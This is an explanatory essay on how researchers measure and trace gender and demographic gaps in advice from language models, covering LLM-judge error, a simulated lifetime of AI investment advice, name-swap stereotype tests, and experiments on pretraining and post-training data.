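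These figures come from two older OpenAI models and from pairs chosen to be close in quality, so they may overstate the problem for clearer cases. Kaplan's judge, which only had to sort answers into a few categories, repeated its label 98.5% of the time. For newer judges, the wording of the instructions can affect scores more than rerunning the judge does. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the prompt's format moved scores by more than 5 points for one pairing of models, while changing one judge's temperature moved scores by at most 0.6 points.

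Random errors can hide a gap in advice. Suppose a judge has to decide whether each answer recommends negotiating. It misses a share $m$ of the answers that do and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those that don't. If these rates are the same for men and women,

$$\text{measured gap}=(1-m-f)\times\text{true gap}.$$

If a judge's false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that builds a judge's error rates into the estimate. But a judge that makes different errors for men and women can create a gap where none exists. Researchers can check for this by having people score a sample from each group without knowing the user's gender.

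Using several judges also helps. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed a safety benchmark in which differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Collecting more answers does not reduce this part of the error. In the two applications where Messing compared standard errors, those that ignored such sources of error were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

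This problem matters less in an audit that compares men with women, because a judge that is equally strict with everyone lowers both averages and leaves the gap unchanged. In Kaplan's comparisons, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the tested models' randomness. Adding questions therefore improved precision more than a better judge would have.

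## Evidence from the questions real people ask

Paired prompts don't measure any gap in advice that arises because men and women ask different questions. Suppose a model that ignores gender recommends putting 70% of savings into stocks when users ask how to make their money grow, and 50% when they ask how to keep it safe. If 60% of men and 40% of women ask about growth, the average recommendation is 62% for men and 58% for women, a gap of 4 percentage points even though the cue effect is zero.

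Now suppose the model also recommends 2 points less to anyone who seems to be a woman. The women's average falls to 56% and the gap grows to 6 points, of which 4 come from the questions and 2 from the model's treatment of gender. In general,

$$\text{gap}=\sum_q\bigl[P(q\mid\text{men})-P(q\mid\text{women})\bigr]\,a(q)+b,$$

where $P(q\mid\text{men})$ is the share of men who ask question $q$, $a(q)$ is the advice a man gets when he asks it, and $b$ is how much lower the figure is for a woman who asks the same thing. Training the model to ignore gender would remove only $b$.

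### Simulating a lifetime of financial advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated both parts for investment advice. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative of the population, and kept the responses of 952. Each person wrote three prompts for an AI adviser: a description of their finances, a request for spending advice and a request for investment advice. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% gave a dollar amount.

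The researchers then simulated the lives of 1,000 people who always follow the advice. Each life starts at 22 with no savings, and every year has the same steps:

1. Draw the prompts of a random respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and replace any personal figures with those of the simulated person.
2. Send the prompts to GPT-5.2, which answers in up to 200 words.
3. Have a smaller model convert the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
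4. Draw the year's pay, employment changes and market returns at random, and update the person's wealth.

In one example, a 23-year-old earning $30,000 asked for a "somewhat safe way" to start investing. The simulation assigned these prompts to a simulated 22-year-old earning $29,480. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, saving 15 to 30% of income, and a cheap index fund or something similar. The smaller model converted this advice into $6,633 of savings, $5,633 of it in diversified stocks.

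Most of the advice was sensible. It led more than 99% of the simulated people to invest in the stock market, with an average of about 65% of their wealth in stocks. They typically retired with over $1 million. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar overall results.

To compare groups, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with prompts from only one group at a time. They kept the random changes in pay, employment and markets identical, so any difference in wealth had to come from the prompts and GPT-5.2's answers to them.

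| Whose prompts | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Total saving | Share in risky assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | Men | −$59,890 (−4.10%) | −0.52% | −3.48 points |
| People with low financial literacy | People with high financial literacy | −$45,878 (−4.11%) | +1.44% | −2.35 points |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | −$99,797 (−5.71%) | −4.32% | −0.17 points |

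Prompts from women and from people with low financial literacy led to less wealth because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks, not less saving. For people without AI experience, the cause was less saving rather than fewer stocks. The remaining differences in the last two columns (−0.52%, +1.44% and −0.17 points) are not statistically significant.

The dollar figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the gender gap runs from about $121,000 less for women to about $1,000 more. The percentage estimate is more precise, at roughly 1 to 7% less for women.

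### Is less wealth a loss?

In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, an article for Stanford's business school, Blumberg (2026) describes users without AI experience as ending up nearly $100,000 "behind". But people who save less also spend more before then, and by the standards of economic theory GPT-5.2 already recommended too much saving. To reproduce its advice in a standard model of lifetime saving, Choukhmane and colleagues had to assume that people value spending next year about 4% more than spending today, whereas most economists assume that people value spending today more. Advice to save a little less might therefore be better, even though it leaves people with less money at 60.

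The gender gap is easier to call a loss. Under standard theory, people should have very high stock holdings early in life because they have decades of earnings ahead of them. For ages 25 to 45, GPT-5.2 recommended less than that, and it recommended even less in response to women's prompts. But holding fewer stocks means less risk, and a woman who wrote that she couldn't afford to lose her savings might welcome the cautious answer.

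People with low financial literacy gave less information about their situation and got less personalized advice as a result, according to Blumberg. Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, would like people to learn basic finance so they can ask better questions. A chatbot could also ask for the missing information. The researchers could not test this in the simulation because each year consisted of one message and one reply. A real user might also add details later.

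Better questions change some of the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues also wrote an "academic" prompt that included the person's full financial details and assumptions about taxes and returns, and instructed GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser. With the ordinary prompts, 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half even when they had savings to draw on. With the academic prompt, only 15% of the rates were multiples of 10%, and spending fell less. But the recommended share of stocks, where the gender gap appeared, hardly changed, so more complete prompts may not be enough to close that gap.

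### Separating the question from the label

The gap of 3.48 points mixes the two parts of the formula. To separate them, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that didn't mention the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. About half the women's prompts therefore told GPT-5.2 that the user was a man, and the reverse. The researchers then fitted the regression

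$$Y=\beta_D\,\text{female author}+\beta_S\,\text{female label}+\delta+\varepsilon,$$

where $Y$ is the recommended share of risky assets and $\delta$ adjusts for age, income and employment. The coefficient $\beta_D$ measures the effect of what women write, whatever the label. The coefficient $\beta_S$ measures the effect of the label, whoever wrote the prompt.

| Source of the gap | Difference in risky assets | Share of the gap |
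| --- | --- | --- |
| Women's prompts | −0.92 points | 63% |
| "I am a woman" label | −0.54 points | 37% |
| Both | −1.46 points | 100% |

The paper rounds this to two-thirds from the questions and one-third from the model's treatment of gender. Given the published standard errors, the model's share could be anywhere from about 22% to 52%. The simulation reuses the prompts of fewer than 800 people many times, so even this range may be too narrow if it doesn't allow for the different prompts another sample of people might have written.

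The split also applies to a smaller gap than the one in the headline result, because the 1.46 points come from prompts that originally left gender out, while the 3.48 points come from all prompts. Choukhmane and colleagues report that the gap is much larger when people state their gender themselves, which women did more often than men. A user who volunteers her gender may also mention a divorce or a pregnancy, so the experiment can't show whether the larger gap comes from her circumstances, the model's response to her gender, or both. The paper still applies the two-thirds figure to the gap in retirement wealth, although the regression measured only investment shares.

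Men's questions were more often about stocks and investment strategies, and women's about debt, bank deposits and credit unions. Blumberg adds that women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", and men words such as "portfolio" and "crypto". Some of this vocabulary probably reflects different needs, since someone with a loan to repay should often hold more cash. But two people with the same finances and tolerance for risk could also get different advice because only one of them knows the word "portfolio". The regression counts both cases as an effect of the question.

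The effect of the label is small for any one user: on savings of $100,000, it moves $540 from risky to safer assets. Choukhmane and colleagues say this shift may reflect reasonable inferences about risk tolerance or biases from GPT-5.2's training data. They also told Blumberg that the model might be adjusting for women's longer lives. This last explanation is not very convincing, because savings that must last longer usually need more growth.

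Salary audits that use a fixed prompt measure only the treatment part of the gap, which comes from how the model responds to the demographic label. They can't show how large the total gap is in ordinary use. For investment advice, most of the gap that the researchers could split into parts would have remained even if GPT-5.2 had ignored the label.

### Replaying real chats with different names

The 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI also started from real questions, but measured only the treatment part. They sorted 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or giving career advice. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. They generated answers to each message under typically male and typically female names.

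GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs. In early trials, the researchers told it which answer had gone to which group, and it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often contradicted itself by saying the same after they swapped the groups. They therefore hid the groups and asked whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would go to whom.

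To check these ratings, people judged 50 pairs of answers. For gender, the average human rating correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86, and the two agreed on the direction in 90% of cases. The correlation was weaker for race, and was only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White users. The gender results are therefore much more reliable than the race results.

In a random sample of chats, harmful gender stereotypes had a net rate below 0.1% in all six models. Rates were highest on open-ended tasks such as writing a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on stories, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, stereotyped pairs were about ten times as common as pairs with the stereotype reversed, so chance explains few of the stereotyped pairs.

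After reinforcement learning, stereotype ratings fell on every task that Eloundou and colleagues tested. They fell most for GPT-4o mini and least for GPT-4 Turbo. The models had already been trained to follow instructions before this stage, so the drop does not measure the full effect of post-training.

### What a rate below 0.1% can hide

A net rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 more stereotyped pairs than reversed ones in every million. But the rate is a poor measure of bias in any particular kind of advice, because it averages over everything people ask. If career advice made up 2% of chats and 1% of its pairs were stereotyped, while all other chats were free of bias, the overall rate would be only 0.02%.

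The rate can also be low even when every answer shifts consistently. If a model told every man to request $142,000 and every woman $140,000, a rater comparing two answers might well see nothing harmful, since the advice is otherwise the same. The salary audits found gaps of about this size by averaging over thousands of answers.

Eloundou and colleagues looked for such shifts in style. GPT-4o rated the answer to the woman as using simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. But its simplicity ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.48, so readers might not notice this difference or might disagree about it.

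Names are also a limited cue. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. Many of the others could have included other information about the user, such as details from an earlier conversation, and the name test would miss any effect of that information.

OpenAI has since changed the test. The version in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, uses over 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. The user gives a name at the start of the conversation, and GPT-4o still rates the answers. OpenAI estimates that these prompts are about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic and divides the score by 10. If 1% of the answers on the test were stereotyped, the published figure would be 0.1%.

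This makes the new scores hard to compare with the 2024 rates. The factor of 10 holds only if the prompts are also about ten times as likely to reveal bias in new models, but OpenAI chose them based on GPT-4o mini's weaknesses. A newer model could do well on these prompts and still show bias on others, and dividing by 10 would then make it look fairer than it is. The scores are more useful for comparing models on these prompts than for estimating how often users encounter a stereotype.

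### Whether people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of what people do after a conversation with GPT-4o. The 2,302 participants were a representative sample of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the advice.

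In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. This figure calls for some caution because 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies said the same. Some participants may have acted on easy suggestions, done what they had already planned, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People who discussed careers were less likely to follow advice than those who discussed health (64.8% against 73.0%).

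Luettgau and colleagues had a model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was, and found no clear drop in how often people followed it as these ratings rose. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice.

Some participants talked to a version of GPT-4o that had their demographic details, survey answers and description of the problem. They followed its advice slightly more often than other participants did (77.7% against 73.6%). The trial can't show which of these details mattered, but it suggests that people are at least as willing to follow advice when the model has their personal details, which is when a demographic difference in the advice is most likely.

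### A difference in advice is not yet a difference in lives

In this trial, well-being dipped temporarily after the conversations about personal problems, but in the longer term it did not differ from that of the hobby group. However, the trial compared personal advice with talk about hobbies, not two versions of the same advice, so it cannot show what happens when a woman gets a more cautious answer than a man.

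The $59,890 gap assumes that people ask for advice every year and follow it exactly until they are 60, and that the model never changes, so it is not a forecast. If only some people follow the advice, the gap should usually shrink. For example, if three quarters of men and three quarters of women adopted the recommended investments, and the remaining men and women invested identically to each other, the gap of 3.48 points would fall to about 2.6. The gap could also grow, for example if men followed the advice more often than women and the advice was to buy more stocks.

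The effect of a chatbot's advice also depends on other people's decisions. A woman who asks for a lower salary because of the advice may still get the employer's standard offer, or she may start on less pay and carry the difference into later raises. An audit of the advice cannot distinguish these outcomes.

The effect also depends on what people would have done without the advice. A third of the respondents in the financial study owned no stocks, and the rest held about 40% of their wealth in them, well below what GPT-5.2 recommended. A woman who followed its advice could end up with a smaller share of her wealth in stocks than a man who did the same, but a far larger share than she has now. If women's current share is lower than men's by more than the 3.48-point gap in the advice, following it would narrow the difference.

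## Tracing the tendency to training data and later training

Audits of advice keep the model fixed and vary the prompt. To show that the training data cause a gap, researchers have to change the data, keep the prompts the same, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once on ordinary text and once on an edited version, and keeps everything else the same. Both models answer the same paired prompts about salaries. If the first model suggests salaries $8,000 higher for men than for women, and the second suggests salaries $3,000 higher, the edit reduced the cue effect by $5,000. The remaining $3,000 could come from text that the developer didn't edit, from later training, or from something in the prompts.

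Retraining is expensive, so most researchers settle for weaker evidence. The table ranks the main designs from weakest to strongest. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training.

| Design | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus correlation | Word counts in the training text and the model's behaviour | Other features of the text may explain the match |
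| Checkpoint comparison | Copies of one model from different points in training | Shows when a tendency appears, but each stage changes many things |
| Swapped fine-tuning data | The same pretrained model after further training on different examples | Tests only the later data |
| Altered pretraining | Models pretrained on original and on edited text | Costly, so the models are small |

### Rewriting the text a model learns from

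The cleanest intervention comes from *Pythia* (2023), in which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released a family of models with 154 checkpoints each and a record of the exact text each model was trained on, in order. This let them return to a late checkpoint and repeat the rest of pretraining with a single change, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this for the last 7% of pretraining in four models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for the last 21% in one of them.

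One test measured how models link pronouns to occupations. For example, a mover greets a librarian and asks where the books are, and the model must choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A score of 50% means the model picks the stereotyped pronoun half the time. The edited text lowered the score at every model size, and the largest model's score fell from above 50% to below it. A second test, which compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, also showed less bias, most clearly in the larger models. The models remained almost as good at predicting ordinary text.

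The text and its order were otherwise identical, so the pronouns are the only plausible cause of these changes. But the experiment does not show that a shortage of feminine pronouns caused the original bias. The edit only changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, for movers and librarians alike. If the test has equal numbers of male and female occupations, a model that always answered "her" would score 50% and look unbiased. Always answering "her" can't fully explain the largest model's result, because its score fell below 50%.

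*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a more balanced edit to the training text of very small models. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger. To test whether extra text alone had an effect, they also trained a version with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated, a control similar to a placebo prompt. Balancing the text stopped the steady growth in bias, while duplication reduced bias only slightly. The pattern held when they repeated the balanced training with different random starting points.

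Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower edit, swapping pronouns only in documents that mentioned the occupations they tested. They conclude that current methods of finding the relevant documents do not fully explain a model's biases. Some of the bias may come from text these methods miss, or from earlier in training.

### When stereotyped preferences appear

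In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked stereotypes throughout training. They tested over 780 checkpoints, including some from models trained from 10 random seeds and on 25 data mixtures. The main models were a Pythia model and three sizes of OLMo 2, an open family with public checkpoints from every stage of training.

Their tests consist of paired sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each sentence, adjusted for length. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable. These are the scores of the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, on a test called CrowS-Pairs:

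| Point in training | All 1,677 pairs | 320 gender pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% |
| 7% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% |
| End of mid-training | 59.7% | 62.2% |
| End of post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% |

Mid-training is a short stage between pretraining and post-training. Yahia and colleagues report that bias rose most sharply within the first 6.82% of pretraining. The table shows that nearly two thirds of the rise during pretraining came in the first 0.5%. The larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia also acquired most of their bias early.

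The untrained model has random weights, yet it prefers the stereotyped sentence in 56.9% of the gender pairs. Something unrelated to stereotypes, such as sentence length, must therefore favour those sentences. Training accounts only for the rise from 56.9% to 64.7%, or 25 of the 320 pairs, rather than for everything above 50%. Later changes were smaller. The gender score rose by 11 pairs between the end of mid-training and the end of post-training, which is too few to establish that post-training made this model more biased.

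Bias rose at about the same time as the models' ability to predict text. Yahia and colleagues suggest that both come from the same source, since a model that learns which words go together also learns the stereotypes those combinations contain. The timing fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because almost everything a model learns early in training will rise together.

### Counting words that occur together

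To test the explanation more directly, Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly the training text associates the words in each pair of sentences. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often each occurs overall:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)P(v)}.$$

Suppose a corpus has 10 million words, and "woman" appears 5,000 times, "emotional" 2,000 times and "rational" 1,000 times. "Woman" has "emotional" nearby 80 times and "rational" nearby 10 times. The raw counts differ by a factor of eight, but "emotional" is also twice as common as "rational", so the association is really four times as strong. In PMI,

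$$\log_2\frac{80\times10^7}{5000\times2000}-\log_2\frac{10\times10^7}{5000\times1000}=6.3-4.3=2.$$

A difference of 2 means a fourfold difference in association, and a positive number means the corpus leans towards the stereotype. The researchers counted how often two words appeared within 40 words of each other, and added 1 to each count so that rare words would not produce infinite values.

They then checked whether the models preferred the stereotype more often in pairs where the corpus leaned towards it, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no such relationship. It appeared by step 2,000 of pretraining in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and stayed fairly stable through post-training in OLMo 2.

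This links particular stereotypes to particular patterns in the text, which is more informative than the timing alone, but it is still a correlation. Text that puts "woman" near "emotional" may also contain stories and jokes that convey the same stereotype without using either word, and removing the word pairs would leave those in place.

Word counts can also show whether a model exaggerates patterns in its training data. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters and its training corpus, Dolma, in *How Far Can Bias Go?*. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. They then used OLMo to generate millions of short texts about the same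 occupations.

The gender splits in the pretrained model's texts closely followed those in the corpus but were more lopsided. On average, the split for an occupation was 25 points from even in the corpus (such as 75–25) and 35 points in the model's texts (such as 85–15). Part of this amplification may come from the counting method, because Thaler and colleagues counted sentences in the corpus but whole texts from the model, and they discarded texts that contained words for both genders.

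### Data recipes and random seeds

Yahia and colleagues also used 25 models with the same design and amount of training but different mixtures of text. This also alters pretraining, but more crudely than the pronoun swap, because it changes thousands of features of the text at once.

Removing Reddit from one training mixture brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar test. But the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests, and the overall scores barely changed (from 56.2% to 56.3% on CrowS-Pairs and from 61.0% to 60.4% on StereoSet). The result is some evidence that Reddit contributes to gender stereotypes, but not that removing it makes a model fairer in general.

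The strictest filter for educational text, which kept only the top 3% of documents in another mixture, had a larger effect. It lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0%, but the StereoSet score by only 2 points.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. A random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training data, so two models trained on the same text can still differ. To measure this effect, Yahia and colleagues compared 10 Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. The table shows the gender scores.

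| Test | Range over 10 seeds | Standard deviation | Range over 25 data mixtures | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowS-Pairs | 56.9–61.3% | 1.3 points | 55.0–66.6% | 2.8 points |
| StereoSet | 62.7–67.5% | 1.4 points | 64.3–69.8% | 1.7 points |

On CrowS-Pairs, scores varied about twice as much between data mixtures as between seeds. On StereoSet, the variation between mixtures was almost the same as between seeds. The comparison is rough because the models used to compare seeds were less than half the size of those used to compare mixtures. Each mixture was also tested with only one seed, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between two mixtures may have little to do with their content.

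Seeds mattered most for the smallest categories. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points across seeds, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the difference is 14 pairs. No seed was reliably better, since the least biased model on one test was not the least biased on the other.

Random variation in training may therefore also explain why two models give different advice. This variation is neither a prompt effect nor a result of the training text's content, and an audit of a single finished model cannot detect it.

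### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the influence of pretraining with that of the examples used in later training. They trained each of two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, which are collections of requests with suitable answers. They call this cross-tuning.

| | Tulu-2 dataset | Flan dataset |
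| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B | Original combination | Swapped |
| T5-11B | Swapped | Original combination |

They trained every combination with three seeds and scored each resulting model on 32 biases. Most were cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. The list also included stereotyping, but the study is mainly about reasoning, not about how models treat men and women.

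Two models were trained on Tulu-2 and two on Flan, but their biases grouped by pretraining rather than by instruction data. When an algorithm sorted the models into two groups by their detailed scores, the groups matched the pretrained model with only two exceptions. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned followed the same pattern.

The groups were not sharply separate, however. A standard clustering measure, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.10 for grouping by pretrained model and 0.03 for grouping by instruction data. With more detailed scores, the figures were 0.07 and 0.03, and both groupings were better than chance. Pretraining had the larger influence, but the instruction data also had some.

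OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, so the text alone may not explain the difference in results. Itzhak and colleagues also used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights, which may limit how far the instruction data could change the models. The Llama 2 and Mistral models had undergone full fine-tuning, which makes this less of a concern. None of the cross-tuning used reinforcement learning, the stage after which OpenAI saw stereotypes decline in ChatGPT models.

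### What post-training leaves in place and what it shifts

Yahia and colleagues tested whether post-training changes how three small models represent stereotypes internally. They weakened the model's preference for the stereotype by adding noise to the word for the group in a sentence, such as "Italy" in a sentence about lazy or diligent people. They then restored the original internal signals at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned.

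Signals from the pretrained version worked almost as well in the post-trained version as that version's own signals, and vice versa. After post-training, the gender preference was 8% stronger in OLMo 2 and almost unchanged in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Post-training seems to have left the learned associations in these models largely intact.

Later training can change the text that models write freely much more. Thaler and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of OLMo wrote about women far more often than the pretrained version did, and one of them wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. The increases were still smallest for occupations that people associate with men.

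Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found the same combination in the newer OLMo 3. They prompted four checkpoints to write stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the pretrained model's after instruction fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If 40% of the pretrained model's characters in an occupation were women, about 68% of the final model's would be.

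The differences between occupations remained very large. If half of the artists were women, the estimates imply that about 89% of secretaries and fewer than 1% of carpenters would be too. Post-training had raised the overall share of women without removing the stereotypes about who does which job.

Part of the first jump may be a prompt effect. A pretrained model cannot reliably follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person story to continue, but told the later checkpoints to write a story. Thaler and colleagues also changed the type of prompt between the pretrained and tuned models. The three later OLMo 3 checkpoints got the same instructions, but the uncertainty ranges for their odds overlap heavily, so the rise from 2.31 to 3.14 is not well established.

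Simple word counts do not explain the shift towards women. The instruction data for OLMo 3 had only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were male. Preference training may partly explain the shift in the earlier model. Thaler and colleagues found that the preferred answers in its data were less skewed towards men than the rejected ones, so the model may have learned from this difference even though both sets leaned male.

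Post-training can also introduce differences. When the prompt stated the character's gender, the pretrained OLMo 3 wrote slightly more varied stories about women than about men. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied and the stories about women only a little more varied. According to the published estimates, this reversed the gap.

### From sentence preferences to advice

None of these experiments measured whether men and women get different recommendations. The sentence tests measure which of two statements a model assigns a higher probability, but the model may never write either one to a user. The stories are closer to ordinary use, but a model that writes a carpenter as a man won't necessarily advise a female carpenter to ask for less pay.

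Yahia and colleagues also tested models with multiple-choice questions about people. The smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training, so their near-zero bias scores were uninformative. The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters. Much larger models might learn the same associations but be better at ignoring them when they are irrelevant.

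These limits help explain how post-training can shrink demographic differences in real chats, as OpenAI found, while stereotypes still appear in one kind of test. The invented figures below show how often a model might use a stereotyped phrase, the reverse of that phrase, or neither.

| | Stereotyped | Reversed | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before post-training | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| After post-training | 0.6% | 0.4% | 99% |

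A sentence test compares only the first two columns. The stereotyped phrase is 1.5 times as probable as its reverse in both rows, so the test would show no change. But post-training would have cut the net rate of stereotyped answers, which is what a user would notice, from 2 points to 0.2 without changing the underlying preference.

This arithmetic shows only that the two findings are compatible, and it may not describe any actual model. OpenAI tested its own chat models, Yahia and colleagues tested small open ones, and neither group ran both tests on the same checkpoints. Still, the arithmetic weakens Yahia and colleagues' conclusion that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. If the aim is to improve what users read, later training may be enough for the kinds of request it covers. The old preference could return on unusual requests, although a stereotype can also persist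 in a model without affecting its advice.

To combine the two approaches, researchers could pretrain one version of an open model on the original text and another on edited text, give both identical post-training, and then send both the same paired prompts about jobs and salaries. They would need several seeds for each version, or a $1,000 difference between their cue effects might be due to chance. Until someone does this with a capable model, the claim that pretraining text causes a particular gap in salary advice remains plausible but untested.

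### What an outsider can do with a closed model

Outside researchers cannot retrain a closed model such as Claude or GPT, and usually cannot see its training data or earlier checkpoints. They can still rule out other explanations for a gap in advice. If the gap persists across several cues and many wordings, exceeds the noise floor and does not appear with placebo prompts, the model has very probably learned to respond to the demographic attribute. These tests do not show which stage of training is responsible.

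Comparing old and new versions of the closed model does little to identify the cause of the gap, because the company may have changed the data, model size and post-training all at once. It is better to run the same audit on an open model with public data and checkpoints. If the gap appears in the open model only after post-training, it is reasonable to hypothesize that post-training also caused the gap in the closed model, but the audit doesn't confirm it.

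Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, so a researcher could train one copy on career advice that treats men and women alike and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then compare how much demographic cues change each copy's advice. A smaller change in the first copy would show that further training can reduce the tendency. It would not show where the tendency came from, and neither would a reduction produced by an instruction in the prompt.

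The company itself can do much more with little extra work, because it already has the checkpoints. It could run the same paired prompts before and after each stage of post-training and publish the cue effects. It would have to write the prompts for the pretrained model as text to be continued, and give the later checkpoints the same text. Otherwise, the effect of a change in the prompt could look like an effect of training.

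## What models infer about a user and when it changes the advice

A model can learn stereotypes in training that don't affect the advice it gives a particular user. It may associate a name with poverty but not infer that a user with that name is poor. Or it may infer that the user is poor and still give the same advice it would give anyone else.

In an informal experiment that one researcher published online in August 2026, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 wrote stories about characters when the prompt gave only their names. The models gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei an income of about $111,000. But when users with these names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both.

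| Question | How researchers test it |
| --- | --- |
| Does the model hold a stereotype? | Ask for word associations or invented characters |
| Does it apply the stereotype to this user? | Ask it to guess, or read its internal state |
| Does the guess change the advice? | Change the guess and compare the advice |

### Associations in models that pass bias tests

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people from different groups, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test. In one prompt, quoted in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), the model has to write either "Julia" or "Ben"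 after each word in a list that mixes family words with office words.

The score adds the share of the words assigned to Julia that are about family to the share of the words assigned to Ben that are about work, then subtracts 1. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means every word follows the stereotype. In a similar test with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score is therefore $5/7+5/7-1=0.43$.

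On the family and career test, GPT-4 averaged 0.76, Claude 3 Opus 0.95 and Llama 2 70B only 0.04. But Llama's score rose to 0.38 and 0.65 when Bai and colleagues tried two other versions of the prompt. A low score on one version is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the association.

The test also forces a choice between two names, and GPT-4 showed less bias when it decided about one person at a time. It answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100% of the time when asked about the humanities.

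Bai and colleagues found that a higher association score predicted more biased decisions, such as choosing Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management. Each one-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word associations may have influenced the decision that followed. The researchers also acknowledge that the decisions closely resembled the association test. A user who asks what salary to request doesn't give the model a second person to compare or a list of stereotyped words.

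### Guessing who is asking

*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models guess a user's identity without any demographic cue. The study gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as how to improve a credit score, and asked for the writer's likely gender, race, income, location and education. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models guessed that the writer was male, White, urban, educated and well off.

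The prompt encouraged guessing because it listed two options for each attribute and did not offer "Unknown". When a second version added that option and warned against stereotypes, models almost stopped guessing gender and race. The high rates in the original test therefore show how models respond to an instruction to guess, not what they infer when someone asks about a credit score.

Panda and colleagues also compared ordinary answers with answers written for a man and for a woman. They report that the ordinary answers were closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 mini guessed male, the average distance was 0.93 to the man's version and 0.96 to the woman's. These values look more like similarity scores, since two answers to the same question usually differ much less. If they are similarities, the ordinary answers were closer to the version for the other gender.

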